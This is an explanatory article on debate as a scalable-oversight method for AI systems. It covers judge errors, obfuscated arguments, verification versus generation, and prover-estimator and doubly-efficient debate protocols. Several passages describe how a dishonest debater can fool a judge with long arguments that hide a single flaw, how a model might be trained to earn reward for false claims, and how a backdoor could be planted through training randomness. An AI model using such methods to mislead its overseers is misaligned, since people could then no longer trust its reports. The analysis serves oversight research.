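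Soundness proofs rely on assumptions about the judge. Shah assumes that the judge never accepts a wrong answer when the answers to its sub-questions are correct. Li and colleagues prove completeness and soundness for a related game, but they define the correct answer to a final question as whatever the human judge answers. Under that definition, if the judge were wrong about sample 7, the mistake would count as the truth, and Alice's false answer could count as correct.

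*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* leaves open whether debate could still work if the judge makes arbitrary errors on a randomly selected set of questions. The questions that reach the judge would not be random, though. If Alice knew which questions the judge gets wrong, she could design her explanations to exploit those mistakes.

### Weaker debaters

The argument so far assumes that Alice can find the best explanation and Bob can find the worst claim in it. If a weaker Alice doesn't know about the pigment and argues from the brushwork instead, she loses even though her answer is true. Li and colleagues assume that an honest Alice can produce the right sub-questions and answer all of them correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make a similar assumption in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, where the AI system must in some sense know the answer to every sub-question.

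A weaker Bob makes it easier for Alice to win. This does no harm if her answer is true and he misses the claim that the judge would find too difficult. If her answer is false, he may point to claim 3. The judge then confirms that Vermeer died in 1675, and the false answer wins with a true final statement. Two copies of the same model would be equally weak, but Harth isn't sure that their weaknesses would cancel out.

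Even if the debaters are equally strong, that may not be enough, because finding a flaw can be much harder than writing the argument that contains it. Li and colleagues point out that the 2018 theorem requires Bob to work out which of Alice's claims are flawed, and that a debater with limited computing power may be unable to do this.

In the game that Li and colleagues propose, Bob only has to understand how the argument fits together. Suppose Alice defends a claim by saying that 66 of 99 published papers support it, when 50 would be enough. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers must not support it. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of catching her. If every level of the debate has the same structure, his chance over three levels is at least 1 in 64. Repeating the game about 190 times would catch her with 95% probability, while the full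 tree would contain nearly a million final claims.

The general result uses a number ρ (rho), which measures how sensitive a conclusion is to errors in its supporting claims. For the 66 papers, ρ is roughly 4. If ρ is no higher than that at each of *d* levels, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. If Alice instead says that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support her, a single error would overturn the majority. Bob can then win by showing that her argument is too sensitive.

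An explanation in Ideal Debate is as sensitive as an argument can be, because every claim in it has to be true. If Bob picked claims at random in the painting debate, his chance of reaching claim 1b would be 1/4 × 1/3, or 1/12. In a debate with ten levels, where each explanation has four claims and only one is false, his chance of picking the false claim every time would be less than one in a million. Ideal Debate therefore requires Bob to be able to recognise the false claim in each explanation.

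### The last judgement

An honest Alice stops only when she can't explain the claim Bob has chosen with simpler claims that would help the judge. The judge has to take the remaining step alone, and Harth regards that step as the only place where a mistake can enter. With claim 1c, for example, the judge has to see that if sample 7 came from the original layer and contains titanium white, then the original layer contains titanium white.

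Demski suggests that a judge who needs help could start further debates about parts of the judgement. Each of those debates would also end in a claim that somebody has to accept or reject without another debate.

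## Is checking the last claim easier than finding the answer?

Debate is worth the trouble only if the claim left for the judge is much easier than the original question. Supporters of the method often point out that verification is easier than generation, but that comparison can refer to several different tasks:

1. finding the answer
2. checking the whole answer and everything that supports it
3. finding the claim where a wrong answer fails
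4. checking that one claim

A mathematician who referees a paper has to check all of it, find any flaw and confirm that the flaw is real. In a debate, the debaters find the answer, check it and look for flaws, and the judge checks only the claim they end on.

The slides for *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* include an invented example. One debater claims it can reverse the function that Bitcoin relies on, which is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. It describes its method in made-up jargon that no judge could assess. The opponent replies that the method will either take more than an hour or fail on at least one of the inputs in an attached list. The first debater then hands over its program, and the judge runs it and finds that it doesn't work. The judge can do this without knowing any cryptography, but needs a computer and assurance that the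 program is safe to run.

Finding the answer doesn't take any less work. According to the slides, if a computation takes *T* steps, an honest debater's work grows in proportion to *T* log *T*, somewhat more than the computation itself.

### A proof in seven claims

Harth takes an exercise from a linear algebra textbook, which is to prove that no operator *T* on R⁷ makes *T*² + *T* + *I* nilpotent. An operator on R⁷ turns each vector, a list of seven real numbers, into a vector in a way that preserves addition and scaling. *T*² means applying *T* twice, and *I* leaves every vector unchanged. An operator is nilpotent if applying it enough times turns every vector into zero.

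The proof looks for a vector *v*, other than zero, that *T* merely multiplies by some number λ. Such a vector is an eigenvector and λ is its eigenvalue. The combination *T*² + *T* + *I* then also multiplies *v* by a number, and this number is always positive, so *v* never becomes zero. Harth splits the argument into seven claims and considers what the judge would need for each:

| Claim | What the judge needs |
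|---|---|
| 1. *T* has a real eigenvalue λ with an eigenvector *v* | A theorem to look up |
| 2. (*T*² + *T* + *I*)*v* = (λ² + λ + 1)*v* | Concepts from linear algebra |
| 3. λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾ | School algebra |
| 4. If α stands for this number, then α > 0 | Little more than school algebra |
| 5. Claims 2–4 imply that (*T*² + *T* + *I*)*v* = α*v*, with α > 0 | Ease with equations |
| 6. Claim 5 implies that applying *T*² + *T* + *I* to *v* *k* times gives αᵏ*v*, which is not zero | Little more than school algebra |
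| 7. Claims 1–6 imply that *T*² + *T* + *I* is not nilpotent | Concepts from linear algebra |

If Bob points to claim 3, the judge multiplies out the bracket, gets λ² + λ + ¼, and adds ¾. That takes a few seconds and doesn't require knowing what λ stands for. Claim 1 follows from the theorem that every operator on a real space with an odd number of dimensions has an eigenvalue. The judge has to find the theorem and check that the space's dimension, seven, is odd, but doesn't have to understand why it is true. For claim 2, the judge must know that applying *T* twice to *v* multiplies it by λ twice. Bob would probably choose claim 2 or claim 7, and Alice would have to explain the concepts behind it.

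In Harth's original wording, claims 5 and 6 say that α*v* and αᵏ*v* are greater than zero, but these are vectors, and a vector can't be greater than zero. The proof only needs them to be nonzero, and the table corrects this. Under the rules of Ideal Debate, Bob could point to the slip and win against an argument that is otherwise sound.

Harth prefers a version with two levels. Alice first gives only three claims: the eigenvector exists, some positive number α satisfies (*T*² + *T* + *I*)*v* = α*v*, and these two facts settle the exercise. She explains where α comes from only if Bob disputes that it exists. In that case, the judge has to follow the algebra but doesn't have to understand why α matters to the exercise. If Bob disputes the third claim instead, the judge can ignore the algebra.

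Someone solving the exercise has to come up with the idea of using eigenvectors. Harth notes that the number seven can mislead people because it looks important, when it matters only that it is an odd number.

Suppose Alice makes the same claim about R⁶, where it is false. Let *T* be the operator that splits the six coordinates into three pairs and rotates each pair by 120 degrees. A vector, its rotation by 120 degrees and its rotation by 240 degrees add up to zero, so *T*² + *T* + *I* sends every vector to zero. Alice can still present the same seven claims, and only claim 1 is wrong, since *T* has no real eigenvalue. A judge who read the whole proof might accept it, because the algebra is correct. Bob points to claim 1, and the judge looks up the theorem and sees that it covers only odd dimensions. Bob therefore wins, but finding the error took someone who knew the subject.

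### Amplification has to find the argument first

In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by asking AI helpers sub-questions and combining their answers. Developers train a new model to imitate the result, and copies of that model become the helpers in the next round. Theorists study an idealised version called HCH, in which every helper is a copy of the same person, who has limited time, perhaps an hour, and can pass sub-questions to further copies.

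Harth describes Ideal Debate as HCH plus an oracle that supplies the best way to split up each question. He compares an honest debater to a professor choosing the clearest proof of a known result, and the person in HCH to a student who doesn't yet know what to ask. Both would probably split 987 × 123 into the same smaller multiplications, but in the R⁷ exercise, a student who has never met eigenvectors would have no reason to ask about them.

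Suppose a true answer has 10,000 possible explanations, and only one is simple enough to use. If the person examines 100 chosen at random, they have a 1% chance of finding it. A perfect debater would find it every time. HCH could in principle search all 10,000, but Harth rules out this kind of brute force because a trained model couldn't imitate such a large search on harder questions.

He also thinks that people find good sub-questions by alternating between asking and answering. In his simplified model, each answer increases a person's understanding by a fixed proportion *c*, so *t* questions multiply it by (1 + *c*)ᵗ. If *c* is 10%, 20 questions multiply understanding by about 7, and 200 by about 190 million. Someone who thinks about a problem for years can ask far more questions than someone with an hour. Helpers partly make up for this by returning complete answers, but the person with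 an hour may still not understand the problem well enough to ask the question that matters. Asking a helper "What should I ask next?" doesn't solve this, because the best next question depends on everything learned so far, and the person would have to put all of that into writing.

A debate judge avoids most of these difficulties because the debaters have already done the searching. The judge still has to follow unfamiliar arguments with little time to learn new skills. Harth suspects this takes only a limited set of skills, since formal logic can reduce any proof to a small number of basic operations. He leaves open how much is lost when a very capable debater has to put its reasoning into text for a human.

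Harth put the chance that debate won't fail for fundamental reasons at "something like 80%". This includes cases where practical problems end the project before anyone discovers a fundamental one, so he put the chance that Ideal Debate itself works lower, at about 60%. He was 85% confident that Ought, a research organisation studying such methods, would not manage to use a structure resembling HCH to solve something like the hardest exercise in a textbook, if each participant was new to the material and had at most 30 minutes. Before writing his essays, he would have said 50–60%.

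These numbers are personal judgements, and Harth says that the 60% can't be tested. He had seen no argument that debate must work or that it can't work in principle. His comparison also assumes perfect debaters, which training would still have to produce. He was discouraged by a report that honest debaters may be unable to tell which of an opponent's claims is false.

### Is verification easier in general?

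Jan Leike argues in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay about OpenAI's plans for making AI systems do what people intend, that evaluating something is easier than producing it in many fields. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and customers can compare smartphones that they couldn't build. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei says that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but anyone can quickly see whether it works.

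Leike's most detailed example is peer review at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes 12, for four reviews of three hours each. Yet when separate committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and agreement doesn't show that the committees were right. Leike gives a higher figure, 94%, for agreement on accepting the highest-rated papers.

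He also names exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than recognising an encrypted picture of a dog. Customers can't judge nutritional supplements without a laboratory, and the market is full of poor ones. Leike says in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that what matters is whether the principle fails for the work we want AI systems to do. He thinks it holds for academic research, including alignment research.

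John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disputes the principle with an example from computer science. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but no method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Generation is therefore easier than verification in this case. In his view, people believe verification is easier because they think of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

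One commenter replied that whoever ordered the program could reject any program that doesn't obviously stop, and ask for a simpler one. Others objected that Wentworth had left out the supporting argument, which can make a claim much easier to check. For example, a semiprime is the product of two primes. Multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633 is easy, but when the primes are much larger, recognising their product as a semiprime means factoring it, which can be very hard. If the person who made the number also provides the two factors, the check is easy again. In a debate, Alice has to supply this kind of support for whatever Bob disputes.

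Wentworth answered that the danger comes from an adversary who looks for cases that will fool the verifier. He said reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. If missing one meant a death sentence, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. The commenter replied that if the same rule applied to authors, nobody would be competent to write papers either.

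The exchange then turned to software security, where an attacker can hide a single weakness anywhere in a program and a defender has to inspect all of it. The commenter conceded that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security problem, but argued that when someone correctly claims it has one, the claim is usually easy to verify. He cited the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that does something harmful. In the entries he had looked at, laypeople could quickly recognise the trick once somebody pointed it out.

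This is much closer to what a debate judge does. The judge only has to confirm a flaw at a named place, not search for it or show that there are no others. Wentworth replied that people wouldn't notice the flaws they can't verify even if these were common, so seeing few of them proves little. He also said that juries are notoriously unreliable, which suggests that ordinary people sometimes can't follow a correct objection when a lawyer makes it. The commenter proposed testing the question on software, where someone who claims to have found a weakness can prove it by breaking in.

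A reader raised the further problem that an AI system may point out one bug after another, each easy to confirm, without giving anyone reason to believe the corrected program is safe. In a debate, confidence that the program is safe has to come from Bob's failure to find a flaw. Leike warns about a flaw that evaluators might not think to look for. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor in an AI model, so a reviewer who doesn't know this would approve malicious training code. If Bob knows about this attack, he can point to the source of the random numbers, but he still has to convince the judge that the attack is possible.

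Wentworth extends his objection in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He believes that most of the goods in his house, such as his fridge, have flaws that would have been worth paying to fix but that he didn't notice because he didn't know what to look for. He therefore expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to receive work with flaws they don't notice, and he puts the chance that Christiano is right about verification at approximately zero. A commenter answered that Wentworth was attacking the claim that verification is easy, when he had set out to refute the claim that it is easier than generation. An undetected flaw in a fridge doesn't show that building a better fridge would be easier than noticing the flaw.

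However, a final statement can be easier to check than the original question is to answer and still be too hard for a debate judge to check. Debate does help a buyer who doesn't know what to look for, because Bob gains by mentioning the noisy compressor. It helps less with Wentworth's harder case, in which an AI system gives him a mathematical proof that one fridge is the best for his long-term values. He says he couldn't check the proof, because he doesn't understand his own values well enough to tell whether it describes them correctly. A debate about the fridge might end on a claim that he will come to care more about quiet than about space, which he can't check today however much the debate narrows the question.

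In another of his examples, a hundred workers each make one part of a product, and the product fails. One worker asks whether his part was at fault, but nobody has the information to answer. As with Plato's lunch, no debate can lead to a claim the judge could verify.

### Measurements on language models

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tried to measure some of these differences by comparing three ways of using a model. They first measured the average quality of a single answer. They then had the model write several answers and kept the one rated best by a discriminator, a model trained to judge answers. Finally, they kept the answer with the least severe criticism, after a human had checked whether the criticisms were valid.

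If choosing answers with a discriminator works better than choosing them with the model's criticisms, the model can detect bad answers without being able to explain what is wrong with them. A debater with that weakness could detect its opponent's lie and still lose. Leike called the gap between the two methods surprisingly small, but he worried that it didn't shrink as models grew. He also reported that people using the model's criticisms found 50% more flaws than people without them.

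On some simple tasks, such as addition and putting words in alphabetical order, choosing answers by criticism worked better than choosing them by discriminator. Saunders and colleagues attribute this partly to the human who checked the criticisms, since the discriminator had no such help. This made the comparison unequal, but the arrangement resembles debate in that the model finds the flaw and a person confirms it. The models were far weaker than current ones, and the tasks weren't hard for humans.

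More recent studies usually ask a model to check an answer without an opponent's help. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight open models on ten differently worded sentences about each. In every case, the models could recognise a correct statement of a fact before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated material, their ability to produce the facts also declined faster than their ability to recognise them.

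The researchers then tested two commercial models, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, on real facts. GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When shown a score, it accepted the correct one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Suppose Alice proposes the correct score and Bob proposes a wrong one. Davidson and colleagues calculate that the model would accept only Alice's score in 70% of cases and only Bob's in 2.4%. In the remaining 28%, it would accept both or neither. The calculation multiplies the measured rates, which assumes that the model judges each score independently.

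Checking an answer is easier than finding it only for facts a model partly knows. The models could neither produce nor recognise the right answer for old lottery numbers, which few websites repeat, but they could do both for recent share prices. A final statement about an obscure fact may therefore be no easier for a model to judge than the original question, unless the debaters can show the model a document.

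Several of the errors that Davidson and colleagues found would matter to a model acting as judge:

- After the researchers changed an invented fact, the open models gave the new answer when asked but accepted both the new and the old one as correct. An outdated claim could win a debate with such a judge.
- Smaller versions of the commercial models kept more of the ability to accept true statements than of the ability to reject false ones. Weaker models that serve as judges may therefore be too willing to agree.
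- Even on share prices, where GPT and Gemini were each more than 90% accurate, they failed on the same questions over twice as often as chance would predict. A judge from a different company isn't a fully independent check.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compares how much it helps to have a language model check solutions to different kinds of task. Checking helped more with logic and mathematics than with recalling facts, and tasks that were easy to solve also tended to be easy to verify. The models were more likely to accept a wrong solution if it resembled their own reasoning. This is a bad sign for debates where the judge and debaters come from the same family of models, because the judge may reason like the debater and miss its mistakes.

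In *Hard2Verify* (2025), models judged individual steps, which is closer to judging a final statement. Three frontier models wrote solutions to open-ended mathematics problems, and human experts marked each step as right or wrong. Each model then marked the steps of its own solutions. On all but a few problems, the share of steps it marked correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. A model that approved everything would have scored the same on both measures, so the models must have caught some of their own errors. But they had to go through every step themselves, which a debate judge doesn't have to do.

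*Variation in Verification* (2025) finds that how well models recognise correct solutions depends on the difficulty of the problem, while how easily errors can be detected depends on the ability of the model that wrote the solution. If more capable models make errors that are harder to detect, the judge's task gets harder as the debaters improve, even when the questions stay the same.

None of these experiments trained a model to deceive the verifier. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that a verifier used for training must be accurate, take much less work than producing an answer, and remain reliable against a model that has learned to earn rewards for false claims. It also argues that only formal checks, such as running a program or applying the rules of a game, currently meet all three requirements, and that human raters and AI judges fail the third if a model is trained hard enough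 against them.

The paper's simulation shows how an inaccurate verifier limits improvement even when nobody is trying to deceive it. The verifier picks the answer it scores highest, and its scores are correlated with the answers' true quality. With a correlation of 0.5 and 4,096 answers to choose from, the improvement is about half of what a perfect verifier would achieve. In the simulation, having more answers to choose from always helps somewhat. But earlier experiments cited in the paper found that, with a learned reward model, the true quality of the answers first rises and then falls as training continues. Unlike a debate, the simulation has no opponent who gains by exposing false claims.

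### The 722 manuscripts

Mathematics is one of the fields where formal checks exist, and it now has more AI-generated proofs than people can review. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. OpenAI says most results each took about three hours of the kind of computation ChatGPT Pro uses for thinking.

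Checking them could take much longer. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that experts usually need months or even years to review a major result, and that the independent mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release have not endorsed the findings. Chip.pl's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026) also warns that verifying the results may take far longer than generating them did. This compares a computer's time with a person's, and the three hours exclude the problems on which the model produced nothing worth publishing. Even so, a person who has to check a whole proof alone can no longer assume that checking it will be quicker than finding it.

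OpenAI had met the same difficulty on a smaller scale in February, when a model attempted ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch reports in *OpenAI model revises proof claim* that, after hearing from experts, OpenAI considered at least five attempts likely to be correct and withdrew its confidence in another that experts had found to be wrong.

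A computer can check a proof if somebody translates it into Lean, a programming language in which every step follows fixed rules. OpenAI did this for all ten results it announced in August. Quartz (2026) reports that the files did not contain "sorry", the word that marks a missing step in Lean. About 42% of the main results in the October manuscripts have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* says the company will add more as they become available. People still have to confirm that the statement proved in Lean is the one the manuscript claims, and Lean can't check whether a result is new or important.

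One day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. A debate could end on whether a sign should be plus or minus, and a judge may be able to settle that in minutes once someone has pointed to the line. For the main results without a Lean version, specialists still have to find any such errors themselves.

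## Can an argument be wrong although every step checked looks right?

In a debate about one of the withdrawn manuscripts, Bob would have to know where the wrong sign was to direct the judge to it. Suppose Alice's proof has 1,000 steps, exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob is sure the theorem is false because it contradicts a result he trusts, but he has to challenge a single step, so he picks one at random. He has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false step and winning. Otherwise, the judge correctly finds that the challenged step holds and approves a false theorem.

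A perfect judge would do no better. Ideal Debate rules this out only by assuming that Bob always recognises the false claim.

### Obfuscated arguments

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in 2020, after testing debate with human debaters and judges. The debaters argued about physics problems before judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. Dishonest debaters first used simpler tricks, such as evading questions or changing the meaning of an ambiguous word halfway through, and the researchers wrote new rules to stop them. But a dishonest debater could still build a long argument with a fatal error that an equally expert opponent couldn't locate.

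The researchers named this the obfuscated argument problem. They believed someone could construct such an argument for every physics question they were studying, though they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. Theorists already knew that the best moves in a debate might take too much computation to find, but the researchers observed that people could often create that situation in ordinary language. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suspect that AI debaters would also come to use obfuscated arguments in some settings.

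The 617-digit number RSA-2048 gives a simple example. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors, and finding them is far beyond known methods. Suppose Alice claims that the number is prime. She picks some number *X* and argues that, apart from 1 and itself, RSA-2048 has no factor below *X* and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which without knowing something about the factors.

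When the debaters were counting primes, Bob could tell which half of the range Alice had miscounted, but here he has to guess which half is wrong each time she splits the range. The debate ends on a claim that one number doesn't divide RSA-2048, which the judge can check with one division. The claim is almost certainly true, because there are more than 10³⁰⁸ candidates up to the square root and only one of them is a factor.

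There is also a general recipe for such arguments. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that both debaters think is as likely to be true as false. She then makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, claim 2 fails because F is false. If A is false, claim 1 fails, but claim 2 holds because logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its first part is false.

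Alice can split claim 1 using another uncertain statement, B. She claims that B implies A, and that if B implies A, then A is true. Both claims hold if A is true, and exactly one fails if A is false. Which one fails depends on B, so Bob again has to guess. If Alice keeps splitting every claim this way, she gets four claims, then eight, and 1,024 after ten rounds. Exactly one of them is false.

### Why "there is a flaw somewhere" does not win

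Bob could truthfully tell the judge that Alice's argument must contain a flaw, but a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long, sound argument. In both cases, the judge hears a complicated argument that one debater trusts and the other doesn't. Every step the judge might check in the sound argument is right, but so is almost every step in the obfuscated one. In the debate about RSA-2048, Alice could even make the same objection to Bob, saying that his proof of the primality test must contain an error she can't locate.

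A judge who distrusts all long arguments would also rule against sound ones. If the judge is 99.9% sure of each of 1,000 independent steps, the chance that all of them hold is about 37%, so a judge who goes by that figure will reject the argument even if every step is true. An expert's own reasons may be short because they rely on concepts learned from experience, but justifying those concepts to a layperson may take a very long argument.

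Checking more steps improves the judge's chances only slowly. If one step in a 1,000-step proof is false, the judge would have to check 950 steps to have a 95% chance of finding it, and a judge with that much time could check the whole proof.

Bob could instead argue that Alice's argument is of a suspicious kind. He might convince the judge that factoring RSA-2048 is much harder than finding a mistake in his own proof. The failure to find a mistake in either would then be stronger evidence for his proof than for Alice's. But a physicist who has solved many similar problems may distrust an argument only because its approach looks needlessly messy, and that experience is hard to turn into steps a judge can check.

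The researchers concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random challenges would expose its flaws. The argument must be either short or robust enough to fail only when many of its steps are wrong. For debaters limited to polynomial time, this requirement reduces the class of problems that debate can decide from PSPACE to MA. Problems in MA have written proofs that a judge can check in polynomial time using random choices.

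### Chance events chosen by a liar

An obfuscated argument contains a false step, but in a dispute about a random process, Alice can mislead the judge without one. Irving and colleagues noticed this weakness in their method of repeatedly halving a long simulation until a single step remains.

Suppose Alice presents 100 heads in a row as a typical record of 100 tosses of a fair coin. Whichever toss the debate ends on, it had a 1/2 chance of landing heads, so the judge has no reason to object. But the chance of 100 heads in a row is (1/2)¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

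This tiny probability doesn't reveal the lie by itself, because every exact sequence of 100 tosses is equally unlikely. The lie shows in the total number of heads, since a fair coin gives between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time. If the rules let Bob point to the total, he can win. Irving and colleagues consider this kind of reply, in which an honest debater names a quantity that changes implausibly, but they doubt that such a quantity exists for every random process.

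They also consider fixing the random numbers in the question, so that every step has one correct result. In a chaotic simulation, however, the debaters would have to learn exactly what follows from arbitrary random numbers, which developers probably couldn't train any system to do. Alternatively, Bob could present a second record that is just as plausible step by step but leads to a different answer, showing that a single record can't settle the question. But a dishonest Bob could do the same to discredit a typical record.

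### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* offers a solution to both problems when the debaters can write out the full argument. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Because the argument is short enough to write out, Bob can go through every step himself and find any flaw. Alice couldn't use her argument about RSA-2048, because writing it out would take more than 10³⁰⁸ divisions. Bob's primality test takes few enough steps to be practical.

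For random processes, the debate works as follows, with the coin as an example:

1. Before each toss, Alice states the probability of heads, which should be 50%.
2. A separate copy of each debater picks a random number between 0 and 1 without knowing the other's choice. The debaters add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point, so 0.70 and 0.55 give 0.25.
3. The toss counts as heads if this result is no higher than Alice's stated probability.
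4. If Bob disputes a probability, he stops the debate, and the judge compares it with the share of heads in repeated samples of that toss. If he never stops the debate, the last result of the computation decides the answer.

If either number in step 2 is random, so is the combined result, and a dishonest debater can't choose how the coin lands. Alice could still make 100 heads likely by stating a 99.9% probability of heads for each toss. But Bob would stop her at the first toss, and the judge would find that the coin lands heads about half the time.

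The same method can handle uncertain human judgements. In the paper's example, a researcher asks Alice to review studies of whether caffeine helps college students learn, leaving out any with clear methodological flaws. Alice excludes one study and says 75% of human raters would agree it has such a flaw. If Bob disputes this, raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. The judge checks Alice's estimate of how people would rate that one study, not the conclusion about caffeine.

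Under the main theorem, Alice wins at least 60% of the time when her answer is true and at most 40% of the time when it is false. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes the verdict more reliable. For a computation with *T* steps, each honest debater's work grows in proportion to *K*²*T* log *T*, and the number of human judgements the judge needs grows with *K*².

*K* measures how much small errors can add up. If nobody misstates any probability by more than δ, the probability of the final answer changes by at most *K* × δ. Suppose the question is whether 100 tosses of a fair coin will give more than 50 heads, and Alice states the probability of heads as 51% instead of 50% on each toss. The chance of a "yes" rises by about 8 percentage points, so *K* must be at least about 8. If *K* grows with the length of the computation, the judge's work grows too.

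Even when *K* is constant, the number of judgements may be large. With the constants in the published protocol, a *K* of 1 would require about 20 million samples of the disputed step. The authors also checked the theorem in Lean, using different constants. The theorem shows only that, for a constant *K*, the number of judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument, not that the method would be affordable with human raters.

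The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, writing out the whole argument for the code review in section 2 would require the coder to document why every part of the program works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. That gives up much of the advantage of following one path through a large tree.

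### Putting probabilities on the claims

Prover-estimator debate, from the 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, keeps the single path. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. If Alice claims that the answer is yes, the debate has these steps:

1. Bob states the probability that Alice is right, and the higher it is, the larger her opening reward.
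2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. If these probabilities imply a different estimate for the claim above, Alice gains if she named the direction of the change correctly and loses if she got it wrong.
5. Alice picks the sub-claim where she thinks Bob is furthest off, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 for that claim.
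6. In the last round, the judge checks the one remaining claim. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's estimate was from the judge's answer and whether she named the direction of the error correctly.

Suppose Alice arranges her 1,000-step false proof in three levels, with ten sub-claims under each claim. Bob says the theorem is false and exactly one of the first ten sub-claims is false, but he doesn't know which, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. When Alice picks one of them, he gives each of its ten parts a 99% chance, and at the last level he gives each step 99.9%. His estimates are consistent from one level to the next, so Alice earns nothing along the way.

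In 999 debates out of 1,000, the judge finds the last claim true. Under the earlier rules, Alice would have won all of these. Here she gains only 0.001 each time, because Bob had already said 99.9%. In the remaining debate, the claim is false and she loses 0.999, which cancels out her gains from the other 999.

An honest Alice does better. Suppose a claim that a drug works counts as true if at least five of nine studies support it, and six do. In this example, the opening reward is one ninth of Bob's stated probability, a change in his estimate counts for one third of its size, and an error in the last round counts in full. Alice's gain is Bob's loss. If Bob says at first that the claim has only a 10% chance of being true, he can admit the truth about the studies later or keep denying it:

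| Bob's estimates | Opening reward | Change in his estimate | Judge's check | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth throughout | 0.11 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 10% for the claim, then the truth about the studies | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 10% for the claim, then a 30% chance that each of the six studies fails to support it | 0.01 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

If Bob tells the truth about the studies, his estimate for the claim rises from 10% to 100%, and Alice earns a third of the difference, or 0.30. To keep his estimate at 10%, he has to say there is a 90% chance that at least two of the six studies will fail. Even if he spreads this doubt evenly, he must give each study a 30% chance of failing. Alice then picks one, the judge confirms that it supports the claim, and she earns 0.30. Bob therefore loses least by telling the truth from the beginning.

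### How stable the argument must be

The example works because the argument is stable. If Bob gives each study at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion is wrong is at most 3ε. The multiplier, here 3, is ρ, the measure of sensitivity that Li and colleagues use. For an argument with ten claims that must all be true, ρ is 10, because ten 10% chances of error can add up to certainty that at least one claim is wrong.

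The first part of the theorem says that an honest Alice can expect a reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any Bob if she has a stable argument with *d* levels and can answer every sub-question in it. In the drug example, this is 1/9, or about 0.11. The second part says that, whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can limit her average reward to about this amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. If she were right 90% of the time in debates like the one about the drug, she could average at most about 0.10 against such a Bob. Developers could therefore use her average reward to check whether training had worked.

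An unstable argument won't help a dishonest Alice, because the second part doesn't require stability, but it won't help an honest Alice either. If all 1,000 steps of her proof are true and Bob still gives the same estimates of 90%, 99% and 99.9%, she earns only 0.001. A three-level argument with a ρ of 3 would have earned her at least 0.012. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true answers from false ones when the only available arguments are unstable. Alice can still win with a true answer if she finds one stable argument for it.

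Stability usually requires several independent pieces of evidence for each claim. In the code review, the coder would supply enough tests that no single one decides whether the program works. But nine studies that rely on the same faulty data are no better than one. The judge can't detect this by checking the studies one at a time, so the judge needs another way to learn whether their errors are related.

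Bob's estimates can also take a lot of computing power. He needs more than Alice, and the upper limit in the theorem includes the factor 2³ᵠ, where *q* is the number of sub-claims at each level. For ten sub-claims, the factor is about a billion. The paper therefore assumes that *q* stays constant as the questions get longer, and the guarantee is most useful when *q* is small.

### Corrections and limits from 2026

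Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised the paper in July 2026 to correct an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. The old definition of stability limited Bob's doubt about each sub-claim given the answers to the others, while the new one limits his overall doubt about each. The appendix still contains a proof based on the old definition.

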